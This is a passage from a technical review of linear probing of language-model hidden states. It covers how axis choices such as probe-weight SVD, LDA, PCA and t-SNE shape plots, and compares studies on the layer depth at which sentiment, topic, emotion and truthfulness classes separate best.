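The singular vectors of the class means, which Kumar and colleagues used, can be quite different from those of a probe's weights. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is the class signal, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and the second is the same noise alone. The class means differ only in the first number, so the axis through them is (1, 0), and the best boundary along it is 63% accurate. A probe can use the axis (1, −1) instead, which subtracts the second number from the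 first. This cancels the noise and separates the classes perfectly.

In real probes, the angle between the weight vector and the difference between the class means can be larger than the 45 degrees in this example. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the two directions in 150 of its probes. It multiplied each weight vector by the covariance of the hidden states, which undoes the noise cancelling, and the product matched the difference between the class means almost exactly (median cosine 0.99). The median cosine between the original weight vector and this product was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees.

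The probe's weights were also less stable than the difference between the class means. The study trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions, and the median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference between the means. A plot on the probe's axes better shows how well a linear readout can separate the classes, but it is harder to reproduce than a plot on the class means.

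Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes the noise into account explicitly. It extends Fisher's criterion from one direction to as many as *C* − 1. For two classes, the direction is:

*v* = *S*_W⁻¹ (mean of A − mean of B)

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the LDA axis is the line through the class means if every class has the same round spread. Otherwise, LDA tilts the axis away from noisy directions, much as a probe does.

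As with the Mahalanobis distance, the difficulty is estimating the within-class covariance matrix *S*_W, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096-dimensional hidden states. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025) reports that this was hard even with 300 dimensions, and that the estimate had to be blended with a simpler, structured matrix. Kumar and colleagues avoided most of the problem by running LDA only within the few directions that had already passed their shuffling test.

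Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use the labels. Its axes are the orthogonal directions along which the points vary most. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) write in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find shows the shells of 48 turtles, from a species whose females are larger than the males. Size is an obvious source of variation among shells, so this is a favourable case for separating the sexes with PCA.

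PCA would fail in the earlier example with a hundred irrelevant axes. It would rank the only axis that separates the classes last of 101, because that axis has a total variance of 5 (1 within the classes and 4 between them), while each irrelevant axis has a variance of 9. A probe trained on only the top components has the same limit. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) fitted its main probes to the first 64 components, so they give zero weight to any class difference outside those components.

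A gap in a PCA plot is still good evidence of separation, because the labels had no influence on the axes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) shows clear separation in PCA plots of two models at the layers where its probes worked best (AUROCs of 0.914 and 0.915). The plots add to the probe scores by showing that the class difference is among the largest sources of variation at those layers. The absence of a gap would have been much weaker evidence against separation.

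The same paper also treats the clusters in its t-SNE plots as confirmation that the classes are linearly separable, but the clusters don't show this. Like UMAP, t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but doesn't preserve straight boundaries. If one class formed a ring around the other, t-SNE could show two separate clusters even though no flat boundary separates the classes. The support for the claim comes from the held-out AUROC.

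It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that classes are inseparable because a plot shows no clusters. *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (2022) found classes that a linear probe could separate but that formed no visible clusters under t-SNE, and recommends always running the probe first. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) plotted hidden states for the same maths problems in several languages, using PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. With all three methods, the languages formed clusters near the input and the output but mixed in the middle layers. A probe might still identify the language easily in those middle layers, because none of the three methods is designed to find differences between languages.

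| Source of the axes | Uses labels? | What determines the axes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of probe weights | Yes | The probe's largest weights | Can fit noise; varies between training samples |
| SVD of class means | Yes | Distances between class averages | Doesn't cancel noise within the classes |
| LDA | Yes | Between-class relative to within-class variance | Needs many examples to estimate the covariance |
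| PCA of hidden states | No | Total variance | Misses class differences that are small by comparison |
| PCA of probe outputs | Through the probe | Variance of the predictions | Depends on the probe's confidence |
| t-SNE and UMAP | No | Which points are neighbours | Doesn't preserve flat boundaries |

### Seven emotions drawn from a probe's output

The method in the fifth row can produce attractive pictures. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, built a dataset of about 400,000 Reddit-style comments. A language model rewrote or generated some of the comments and labelled each one as joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, disgust or neutral. At each chosen layer, they trained a probe on the last token's hidden state. They used PCA to reduce the probe's seven output probabilities for each test comment to two dimensions, and drew density contours for each emotion.

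| Relative depth | Accuracy in Qwen3-4B | Accuracy in LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.25 | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 0.5 | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 0.75 | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 1 | 78.8% | 76.7% |

In the contour plots for Qwen3-4B, the emotions separate between layers 9 and 27, and the plot for the final layer, 36, looks nearly the same as the one for layer 27. Probe performance falls by one percentage point between those two layers, which is too small to see in the plots but larger than chance variation in a test set of around 21,000 comments would normally produce. However, each probe had only one pass through its training data, so the drop could partly reflect how quickly each probe learned.

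Zhang and Zhong describe the plots as the model's internal geometry of emotion, which goes too far for two reasons. Their probe was a small neural network with a hidden layer, so it could separate classes that no flat boundary could. The plotted points are also predictions, so their position depends on the probe's confidence. For example, scores of 1, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 58%, but multiplying the probe's weights by five would raise that to 99% for the same hidden state. The clusters would tighten even though the hidden states and predicted classes stayed the same.

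The contours can also hide errors. Zhang and Zhong drew them at 25% and 50% of each emotion's peak density. For a bell-shaped cloud, the outer line leaves out a quarter of the points and the inner line leaves out half, so emotions can look separated even when the probe gets a fifth of the points wrong. Overlap in the plots can mislead too. Anger and disgust overlap almost entirely in the final-layer plots of all four models shown, but the probe may still tell them apart, because its seven probabilities can vary in six dimensions and the plots show only two. The tables of errors that Zhang and Zhong print alongside the plots are better evidence of whether the probe confuses the two emotions.

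### Separation from coin tosses

Any method that uses labels can find a separation even when the labels are arbitrary. For example, *d* + 1 points in *d* dimensions are in general position if none of them lies in the flat space through the others. We can give each of these points any score we choose by solving *d* + 1 linear equations, one per point. There are also *d* + 1 unknowns, the *d* weights and the offset, and general position guarantees a solution. A flat boundary can therefore separate the points under any two-class labelling, including one chosen by coin tosses. With twice as many points, half of all possible labellings are still separable.

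For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the guarantee covers up to 4,097 examples, more than many probing studies have. A probe fitted by least squares can then give every training example exactly its target score, so each class shrinks to a single dot in a plot on the probe's axes. This can happen even with random labels, so the dots are not evidence that the hidden states separate the classes in any meaningful way. Plotting held-out examples exposes the problem, because with random labels they scatter over the same area regardless of class. A second panel with shuffled labels lets readers compare the two cases, much like the control tasks described earlier.

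### Axes that rotate, and classes that hide

Suppose three classes are equally distinct, with weight rows pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Both squared singular values are then 1.5, so any rotation of the two axes is equally valid. When the values are nearly equal, a slightly different training sample can rotate the whole picture. Each singular vector can also switch sign, which produces a mirror image. It is therefore safe to give the first axis a meaning, such as "positive versus negative emotion", only if its singular value is clearly larger than the next.

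With three classes, the rotation is harmless unless someone assigns meanings to the individual axes, because the plane stays the same. With more classes, the second and third singular values might be nearly equal. The rotation then mixes an axis in the plot with one outside it, so classes can appear in the plot or disappear from it between training runs. Zhou and colleagues tested for this instability by training their probes from three random starting points. In DINOv2, the subspaces of up to 16 directions had a similarity above 0.93 across runs, but agreement was low from about the 64th direction onwards.

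Two classes can also overlap in the plot because the axis that separates them comes third, even when the first two axes account for most of the squared weights. For example, if four classes have the rows (3, −1, 0), (−3, −1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1), the squared singular values are 18, 4 and 2, so the first two axes account for 92% of the squared weights. Yet classes three and four have identical weights on both of those axes and differ only on the third.

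### One panel per layer

Papers often show such plots from several layers side by side to illustrate the classes separating. But each panel normally has its own axes, so comparing the panels for layers 20 and 21 doesn't reveal how far a cluster moved between those layers. A cluster may appear to move from left to right only because the axes changed. Using one layer's axes for every panel makes the positions comparable, but the plots then show only how well the classes separate along that layer's directions. The classes can seem to merge when the directions that separate them have only rotated.

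*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has a figure of this kind. The study inserted concepts into the hidden states of three models at one of ten positions, then plotted later hidden states to show whether they cluster by position. The states for different positions largely overlap just below layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, layer 17 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and layer 29 in Gemma-3-12B, but form ten separate clusters at those layers. At the last layer, the clusters stay well separated in Qwen and Gemma but partly mix again in LLaMA.

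The study fitted a new PCA for each panel and drew three components, so the plot can't show whether LLaMA's clusters mixed in the hidden states or another source of variation took over the leading components. Each point is also an average over 30 groups of hidden states. If the groups vary independently, averaging makes the clouds about 5.5 times narrower than those of the individual groups, so the clusters would look much cleaner than the hidden states themselves.

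Panels also differ in scale. Hidden states in the residual stream vary widely in length, so Kumar and colleagues repeated their analysis with every hidden state rescaled to the same length. If the plotting software fits each panel to its own data, two layers with the same relative separation can look identical even when their distances differ tenfold.

### Do two probes use the same directions?

Because individual axes can rotate, a sound comparison of two probes has to compare the subspaces they span. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, did this for four models that answer questions about images. The images contained one to nine objects. One probe predicted the true number from a hidden state, and another predicted the number the model would give. The comparison takes the top *k* singular directions of each probe, as the columns of two matrices,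 and multiplies them:

ρ₁, …, ρ*ₖ* = singular values of *V*_trueᵀ *V*_answer

Each ρ is the cosine of the angle between a direction in one subspace and its match in the other, starting with the pair that matches best. The average ρ is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Rotating the axes within either subspace doesn't change the average.

The linear probes overlapped only partly, and the nonlinear ones hardly at all. El-Shangiti and colleagues infer that the models represent the correct count but read out their answers along different directions. This is plausible, but the average overlap needs to be compared with two values. One is the overlap between unrelated subspaces, which is close to zero (about 0.04 for eight directions in 4,096 dimensions). The other is the overlap between two probes trained on different samples with the same labels, which would fall short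 of 1 because probe weights are unstable. This second comparison matters most when the two sets of labels are nearly the same. The best model counted correctly in 92% of one set of images, so the two probes for that set had almost identical labels, and a low overlap might mostly reflect unstable weights. The two probes could also come from different layers, which might reduce the overlap, although it was low even when the layers were close together.

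Kumar and colleagues used only the smallest angle, and counted two labels as sharing directions if that angle was more than 10 degrees below the angles for nearly all random pairs of subspaces. Between 78% and 91% of their pairs of arithmetic labels met this criterion, partly because the labels are related. For example, the units digit of 23 × 17 depends entirely on 3 × 7, so a probe for one will partly pick up the other. The same could happen with related emotions, or with topic and tone.

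### A checklist for multi-layer figures

1. Are the points held out? If labels helped to choose the axes, clusters of training points prove nothing.
2. If the axes come from PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, is there also a probe score? Without one, mixed colours don't establish that the classes are inseparable.
3. What is each point? It may be one input, an average over many inputs or the output of a probe. If the figure has only contours, find out what share of the points lies outside them.
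4. How many axes does the label need, and how close are the second and third singular values? For more than three classes, look for a plot of the third axis or a table of which classes the probe confuses.
5. Did the researchers refit the axes for each panel? If so, compare how far the classes overlap and disregard where they sit.
6. Do all panels have the same scale and the same normalisation? Check the last one in particular, since it may include an extra normalisation.
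7. Does the picture survive a new training sample or random seed?
8. Does held-out accuracy change along with the picture? If the clusters blur near the output while a newly trained probe does just as well, the axes may be responsible.

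## At what depth do classes separate best in language models?

Classes usually separate best between the middle of a language model and about three-quarters of the way through it. How the separation changes after that depends mainly on the label. By the last layer, sentiment classes usually separate less well, true and false statements separate about as well as before, and topics often separate as well or better.

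### Sentiment fades, but topic mostly doesn't

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models, including Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for vectors that represent whole texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gains ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

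This is weaker evidence of a late decline in class separation than it may seem. The tasks include clustering and reranking texts, so only some of them test whether a classifier can separate labelled classes. Also, when there are many layers, at least one will usually beat the last by chance. If the scores of 24 layers differed only by chance, the last layer would score highest on only one task in 24, on average.

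Comparing the last layer with a fixed depth avoids most of this problem. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* for nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states over each text's tokens, fitted a logistic regression (a linear probe) and measured its accuracy on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. For the last layer, they used the hidden state before the final normalisation, so the probes at every depth were fitted to the same kind of vector.

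At a relative depth of 0.6, each model's average accuracy was between 1.1 points below and 1.3 points above its last layer's. Across the nine models, the earlier layer was 0.5 points better on average. Even choosing the best layer for each model after seeing the test scores improves on the last layer by only about one point.

These averages combine tasks that behave very differently. Grouping the 24 tasks by type of label gives:

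| Label | Tasks | Accuracy at depth 0.6 minus accuracy at the last layer | Model–task pairs in which depth 0.6 was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8 | +3.8 points | 66 of 72 |
| Topic or news category | 10 | −1.2 points | 35 of 90 |
| Other (sarcasm, clickbait, grammar, law) | 6 | −1.1 points | 26 of 54 |

The largest gain over the last layer was on a set of Polish reviews, where mean accuracy was 53.2% at depth 0.6 and 44.3% at the last layer. The last layer did better at classifying tweets by topic, with 66.9% compared with 62.2% at depth 0.6. So in this study, the late drop in accuracy is largely in sentiment classification.

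The best depth also depends on the model. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify the category of an encyclopedia entry, accuracy was higher at the last layer than at depth 0.6 in all the Qwen and Gemma models, but lower in all three Llama models. It rose from 82.4% to 91.3% in Qwen3-4B and fell from 93.3% to 91.3% in Llama 3 8B. A layer profile measured in one family may therefore be wrong for another, even when the texts and labels are identical.

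Odonnat and colleagues also probed the vectors inside each layer. Probes were usually most accurate on the normalised copy of the residual stream that the MLP block takes as its input, norm(*a*) in the equations from the first section. Accuracy on this vector peaked at a depth between 0.5 and 0.7 in all nine models, at around 0.7 in the Qwen models and 0.5 in the other two families. At depth 0.6, probes on this vector were on average 2.4 points more accurate than probes on the last hidden state, though the two vectors differ in type as well as depth.

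The score at a given depth can depend heavily on the type of vector used. On Siswati news, Llama 3 1B scored only 51.6% with the hidden state at depth 0.6, but 74.4% with the normalised vector from the same layer. The last hidden state scored 70.8%. The topic was clearly present at depth 0.6, but the plain hidden state was a poor way to read it. One possible reason is that tokens with very long vectors dominate an average taken without normalisation. A dip in scores at the middle layers can therefore come from the choice of vector, as can a dip at the end.

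### The dip in entropy

Skean and colleagues looked for an explanation of the strong middle layers in how varied the hidden states are. Their main measure needs no labels. It puts the hidden states of a prompt's tokens into the rows of a matrix *Z* and computes the eigenvalues λ of *ZZ*ᵀ, which show how the tokens' total squared length is divided among perpendicular directions:

*p*ᵢ = λᵢ ÷ (sum of all λ)

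prompt entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

With two directions, the entropy is 0.69 if their shares are equal and 0.06 if one has 99%. Low entropy therefore means that a few directions account for nearly everything in the prompt's hidden states.

In Pythia-410M, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. The dip deepened during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. It was also deeper in larger Pythia models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Prompts with many repeated tokens lowered the entropy of the middle layers further, and random tokens raised it mainly in the first few layers. BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a position, had high entropy throughout. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, had a flatter curve than Pythia.

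Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as compression, in which the middle layers discard noise and keep what matters for the task. In Pythia-410M, entropy and their other measures were strongly related to task performance across layers. But all these quantities change with depth, so they can easily be related across a couple of dozen layers without one causing another. BERT also complicates the explanation, because its intermediate layers outperform its last one even though it has no pronounced dip.

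Low entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the model has discarded anything. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens whose hidden states all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The entropy is 2.30. If one of these vectors grows to a length of 100 and the other nine stay the same, the entropy drops to 0.01, but a probe that reads one of the other nine positions would give the same output as before. Skean and colleagues found that the drop in entropy appears mainly after a block's output is added to the residual stream, and is mild in the block outputs. Either a few very long vectors in the residual stream or real compression could produce that pattern.

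### One steep fall

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reports a much larger decline in one of three models. The inputs were 1,600 short maths questions in matched pairs, half of them with no valid answer, such as 84 ÷ 0 or the square root of −9 in the real numbers. The probes used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the question had an answer. In Qwen-7B, the AUC peaked at 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 and fell to 0.845 at the last layer. It peaked at 0.932 in Mistral-7B (layer 16 of 32) and at 0.956 in Llama-3.1-8B (layers 13 and 17 of 32), and in both models it stayed close to the peak up to the output.

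The probe behind these figures used only part of each hidden state. Du and Hu first applied PCA to the answerable questions and removed the subspace of their leading components from every hidden state, to strip out whatever the answerable questions have in common, such as topic and phrasing. But those directions can also help separate the classes. In a later comparison at single layers, a linear classifier on the full hidden states matched or beat one on the stripped states in three of four cases. If the class difference in Qwen's last layers moved into the directions that Du and Hu removed, their probe would miss it, but a probe on the full hidden states could still find it.

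Du and Hu describe this sweep as an early pilot for choosing layers, and none of their main conclusions depend on it. It shows that AUC can decline by 0.12, but also that two models of similar size, given the same questions and probe, needn't have such a decline.

### Rise, then plateau

For emotion, several studies find that separation rises until the middle of the model and then levels off. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) gave ten chat models descriptions of events such as "A housemate came at me with a knife". Each writer had labelled their own event with one of 13 emotions. The prompt ended where the model should name the emotion, and probes predicted the label from the hidden state of the last token. In all ten models, probe accuracy rose until around the middle layers and changed little afterwards.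 Llama-3.2-1B peaked by layer 10 of 16, a relative depth of 0.63.

The design of this experiment almost rules out a late decline, however. Tak and colleagues kept only the events for which the model predicted the same emotion the writer chose, at least 2,700 out of 6,800. The model makes that prediction by multiplying the last hidden state by the unembedding rows for the 13 emotion words and taking the highest score. Those rows therefore form a linear classifier that is correct on every event they kept, so the classes must be perfectly separable at the last layer. A trained probe could do worse only by failing to find a separating boundary. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about emotions that the model isn't about to output.

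This may partly explain why the separation of emotions holds steady here while that of sentiment weakens in Odonnat and colleagues' results. They didn't prompt the model for a sentiment, and they averaged over all tokens, most of which come before words unrelated to the label. Zhang and Zhong's probes for seven emotions, which used the last token of ordinary comments, are an intermediate case. In both Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, their accuracy at the last layer was about one point below its highest measured value.

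An emotion can also separate earlier if the prompt names it. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.2-3B to respond to everyday scenarios with one of six emotions, and plotted the hidden state of the last token. In the plots, the six emotions form clusters from layer 9, and their arrangement is stable from layer 12 to the last of the 28 layers. Anger lies close to disgust, and sadness close to fear.

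Those plots show when emotion becomes a leading source of variation, which can be much later than when a classifier could first detect it. Each scenario appeared in six versions, one per emotion. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average of each scenario's six versions from each version, which removed the differences between scenarios that had hidden the emotions. The emotions then formed distinct groups after the first layer, and a linear probe separated them perfectly. The visible change from layer 0 to layer 9 is therefore at least partly due to emotion growing relative to everything else in the hidden state.

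The profiles for truthfulness are similar, and they come from probes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, whose PCA plots came up in the previous section, tested three chat models that had been compressed to 4-bit weights. The study used 400 items from each of four datasets, half of them with a true answer or claim and half with a false one, and read the last token of the answer. On three of the datasets, the linear probes worked best at these layers:

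| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.914 at layer 13 | 0.904 at layer 16 | 0.915 at layer 19 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 at layer 17 | 0.960 at layer 14 | 0.921 at layer 20 |
| HaluEval (questions with the evidence supplied) | 0.998 at layer 15 | 0.998 at layer 18 | 0.997 at layer 19 |

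The values are AUROCs. The peaks lie at a relative depth of 0.41 to 0.56 in Llama and Mistral, and 0.68 to 0.71 in Qwen. The Qwen models also peaked later than the others in Odonnat and colleagues' results.

After the plateau, the curves fall slightly near the output in all three models. With only 80 test items per dataset, a small fall could be chance, but that is less likely because it appears in so many of the curves. The ratio of the distance between class means to the spread within classes also rises through the early layers and then levels off. This matches the probe results, although the two measures often differ.

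### Still rising at the last layer?

The evidence that separability keeps rising to the output is weaker than the evidence for the other common shapes. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, compared texts on six scientific topics in 11 models and found that the topics became more separable in deeper layers. This fits the topic tasks in Odonnat and colleagues' study, where the last layer was on average 1.2 points better than depth 0.6. But neither a general increase with depth nor a comparison between two depths rules out a small drop in the final layer or two.

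People sometimes also include in this group the label of whether a model has solved a problem correctly. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied three models that write out their reasoning before answering. They recorded the hidden states at every layer at the start and end of the reasoning, and subtracted the start states from the end states. They then averaged these differences separately over 10,000 correct solutions and 10,000 incorrect ones. Their method labels a new solution as correct or incorrect by which average is closer to its own difference.

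On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, CLUE correctly classified 80.9% of Nemotron-1.5B's solutions and 81.1% of Polaris-4B's. The Polaris result is less impressive because CLUE's error rates imply that about 78% of Polaris's solutions were correct, so labeling every solution correct would have scored about 78%. For Nemotron, giving every solution the same label would have scored at most 55%, so Nemotron's hidden states clearly carry a signal about correctness.

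CLUE averages the distances over all layers before making a decision, so it can't show where in the model that signal is strongest. Its accuracy is compatible with any of the shapes in this section. Di Cicco's probes for a related label, whether the model's code will pass its tests, can't show this either, because they covered only the last eight layers.

### Early peaks and valleys

Some labels separate early. Harada and Hamada's probes for the personality trait behind a questionnaire statement were already accurate at a relative depth of 0.2 and remained accurate through the last layer. Information about the word at the current position peaks even earlier, as in the small left-to-right models that Voita, Sennrich and Titov studied. Similarly, in Hewitt and Liang's control task, a probe recovered arbitrary word labels more often from ELMo's first layer than from its second.

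Classes can also be distinct near the input and output but mixed in the middle layers. The plots in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* show this pattern for the language of a maths problem. Plausibly, the model represents a problem in much the same way in any language, then needs the language again to choose words for the answer. However, this evidence comes from plots, and a probe for the same label might still score high at every depth.

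### How common is the late decline, and how large?

Odonnat and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how often accuracy declines in the late layers. The hidden state at depth 0.6 gave higher accuracy than the last one in 127 of their 216 combinations of model and task, or 59%. This figure only approximates the frequency of a late decline, because it misses cases in which accuracy peaked at another depth and then fell, and includes others in which the difference is too small to matter. Still, it suggests that a decline is only somewhat more common than no decline, except for sentiment, where the earlier layer was more accurate 92% of the time.

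The size varies more than the frequency:

| Study and models | Label | Token | Measure | Best or middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odonnat and colleagues, nine models | Sentiment, eight tasks | Average of all | Accuracy | 54.5% (depth 0.6) | 50.7% |
| Odonnat and colleagues, nine models | Topic, ten tasks | Average of all | Accuracy | 63.4% (depth 0.6) | 64.6% |
| Du and Hu, Qwen-7B | Unanswerable maths | Last of prompt | AUC, reduced hidden states | 0.963 | 0.845 |
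| Du and Hu, Mistral-7B | Unanswerable maths | Last of prompt | AUC, reduced hidden states | 0.932 | Close to peak |
| Zhang and Zhong, Qwen3-4B | Seven emotions | Last of comment | Accuracy, nonlinear probe | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Zhang and Zhong, LLaMA 3.2-3B | Seven emotions | Last of comment | Accuracy, nonlinear probe | 77.6% | 76.7% |
| Di Cicco, Qwen3-4B | Code will pass tests | Last of prompt | AUC | 0.878 | 0.873 |

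The decline is typically about one percentage point, but about four for sentiment. Only Qwen-7B on unanswerable maths comes near the collapse that some plots suggest, and its probe used only part of the hidden state. In every row, the last layer still separates the classes far better than chance.

### Do wider models separate classes better?

A probe has more directions to use when a model's hidden states have more dimensions. This effect is hard to isolate because larger models usually have more layers as well. Skean and colleagues' finding that the entropy dip deepens with model size has this problem, as do most comparisons within a model family.

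Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are a better pair for comparing widths. Both have 36 layers and 32 attention heads and were trained on 36 trillion tokens, but the hidden state has 2,560 dimensions in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. In the tests by Odonnat and colleagues, the wider model's accuracy was 1.0 points higher at the last layer (57.6% against 56.6%) and 1.6 points higher at depth 0.6 (58.3% against 56.7%). On the normalised vector at that depth, it was 1.7 points higher.

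Greater width goes with slightly better separation, and the middle layer benefits a little more than the last. This doesn't establish that width itself is the cause, because the larger model also has wider MLP blocks and twice as many parameters, so it may have learned more about the texts. A more direct test would be to project its hidden states onto 2,560 random directions before fitting the probe. If the advantage survived, the probe's extra coordinates couldn't explain it.

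### Do harder concepts separate later?

*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and harder ones in deeper layers. If this "concept depth" hypothesis is right, we should be able to use a label's difficulty to predict the layer where its classes separate best.

Some of the evidence fits. Du and Hu noticed that division by zero and square roots of negative numbers tended to peak earlier than questions that take several steps to check, such as whether a matrix has an inverse, although they give no figures. In the emotion studies, which also fit, Llama-3.2-3B formed clusters for an emotion named in its instructions at a depth of 0.3 to 0.4, whereas Llama-3.2-1B took until about 0.6 to separate emotions that it had to infer from an event. The models and measures differ, so this is suggestive at best.

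Other results contradict the hypothesis, at least if "hard" means hard for a probe to classify. TruthfulQA was the hardest of the hallucination datasets and HaluEval one of the easiest, yet the linear probes peaked earlier on TruthfulQA in Llama and Mistral, and at the same layer on both datasets in Qwen. In Odonnat and colleagues' study, the DBpedia categories were the easiest labels, with 91% accuracy at the last layer, but six of the nine models classified them better there than at depth 0.6. All nine models did better at depth 0.6 on the Polish reviews, where accuracy was below 55% at both depths. Accuracy is a crude measure of difficulty, though, because it also depends on the number of classes and on how well a model knows the language.

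A label that separates poorly at one layer may separate well at a deeper one, or it may never separate well. At the single layer that Du and Hu chose for each model, the AUC for division by zero was at least 0.97 in all eight models of an earlier comparison, while for matrices without an inverse it fell as low as 0.55. The second label is harder, but these results don't show whether a deeper layer would have separated it any better.

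The layer where a probe performs best is a poor measure of depth when its score is nearly flat across layers. On simple statements about topics such as capitals and chemical symbols, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B worked best at layer 32, the last layer, but its AUROC was 1.00 at several late layers, so the choice among them was arbitrary. Judged by the peak alone, the easiest dataset would seem to separate at the greatest depth. The hallucination study found a similar plateau for Llama on HaluEval, with an AUROC of about 0.998 from layer 12 to layer 24. A fairer measure would be the first layer where the AUROC comes within, say, 0.01 of its maximum. By that measure, Llama reaches its plateau on HaluEval by about layer 12, almost the same depth as its peak on the much harder TruthfulQA.

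A narrower version of the hypothesis may still hold, in which the depth where classes separate best reflects how many steps the model needs to work out the label and has little to do with how accurately a probe can read it. This would explain both the matrices and the inferred emotions. To test it, researchers would need labels that differ only in the number of steps, probed on the same texts, in the same model and at the same token position.

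## What makes the classes separate as depth increases?

Classes separate because attention and MLP blocks add different vectors to the hidden states of different classes. Before normalisation, each block changes the difference between two class means by simple addition:

difference after the block = difference before it + difference between the block's average outputs for the two classes

A block whose average output is the same for both classes leaves the difference between the class means unchanged, though it may add noise. The classes become more separable only if some blocks produce outputs that depend on the label, and the resulting differences add up faster than the noise.

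### Gathering evidence and computing with it

Suppose every text in a dataset ends with a full stop and a probe reads the hidden state there. The embedding of the full stop is the same in a joyful text as in an angry one, so the probe starts at chance (unless the length of the text reveals the label). Any other information about the label has to come through attention, which copies it from words such as "delighted" or "furious". This transfer accounts for part of the rise in a last-token profile. A profile that averages over all tokens starts higher, because the average already includes the embeddings of those words.

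Copying isn't always enough. In the earlier example, no straight line could separate joy, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from anger, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). An MLP can make them separable with two neurons. One outputs *x* + *y* when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −(*x* + *y*). Their outputs sum to 2 for both joy points and 0 for both anger points. If the MLP writes this sum into the residual stream as a third coordinate, the plane where that coordinate equals 1 separates the classes.

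Some labels need several of these steps in order. In "Not a single scene was dull", attention first has to bring "not" to the position of "dull". An MLP can then combine the two, and a later attention block can carry the result to the full stop. No single layer can do all of this, so a probe at the full stop can't use the combined result until a few layers in.

### Adding up small contributions

Separation can also grow because many blocks each detect the label weakly. Suppose each of *n* updates moves the class means a further δ apart along the same direction and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of *s*. The gap grows to *n*δ. Variances add, so the noise grows only to *s*√*n*:

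gap ÷ noise = *n*δ ÷ (*s*√*n*) = √*n* × δ/*s*

Quadrupling the number of updates therefore doubles the ratio. With δ = 0.5 and *s* = 1, a single update is almost useless, but 64 of them, as many as a 32-layer model has blocks, separate the classes almost completely:

| Updates | Gap ÷ noise, independent noise | Accuracy | Gap ÷ noise, correlated noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.5 | 60% |
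| 4 | 1 | 69% | 0.88 | 67% |
| 16 | 2 | 84% | 1.26 | 74% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 1.48 | 77% |

The last two columns relax the least realistic assumption, that the noise is independent. Later blocks take the output of earlier ones as input, so if an early block misclassifies a sarcastic review as praise, later blocks will tend to repeat the error. With a correlation of just 0.1 between the noise in any two updates, accuracy cannot exceed 79%, however many layers the model has. Accuracy therefore rises with depth and then flattens, as it does in many measured profiles.

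A retrained probe can reach the same ratio, √*n* × δ/*s*, even if each update lies along its own perpendicular direction, because the probe can combine the directions. In that case, though, the distance between the class means grows only to δ√*n*, no faster than the total noise, so Henry's *S* stays at δ/*s*. A rise in probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that the blocks write along a common direction.

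### How a truth signal can form

Next-token prediction may indirectly reward a model for representing truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that detects one can better predict the next.

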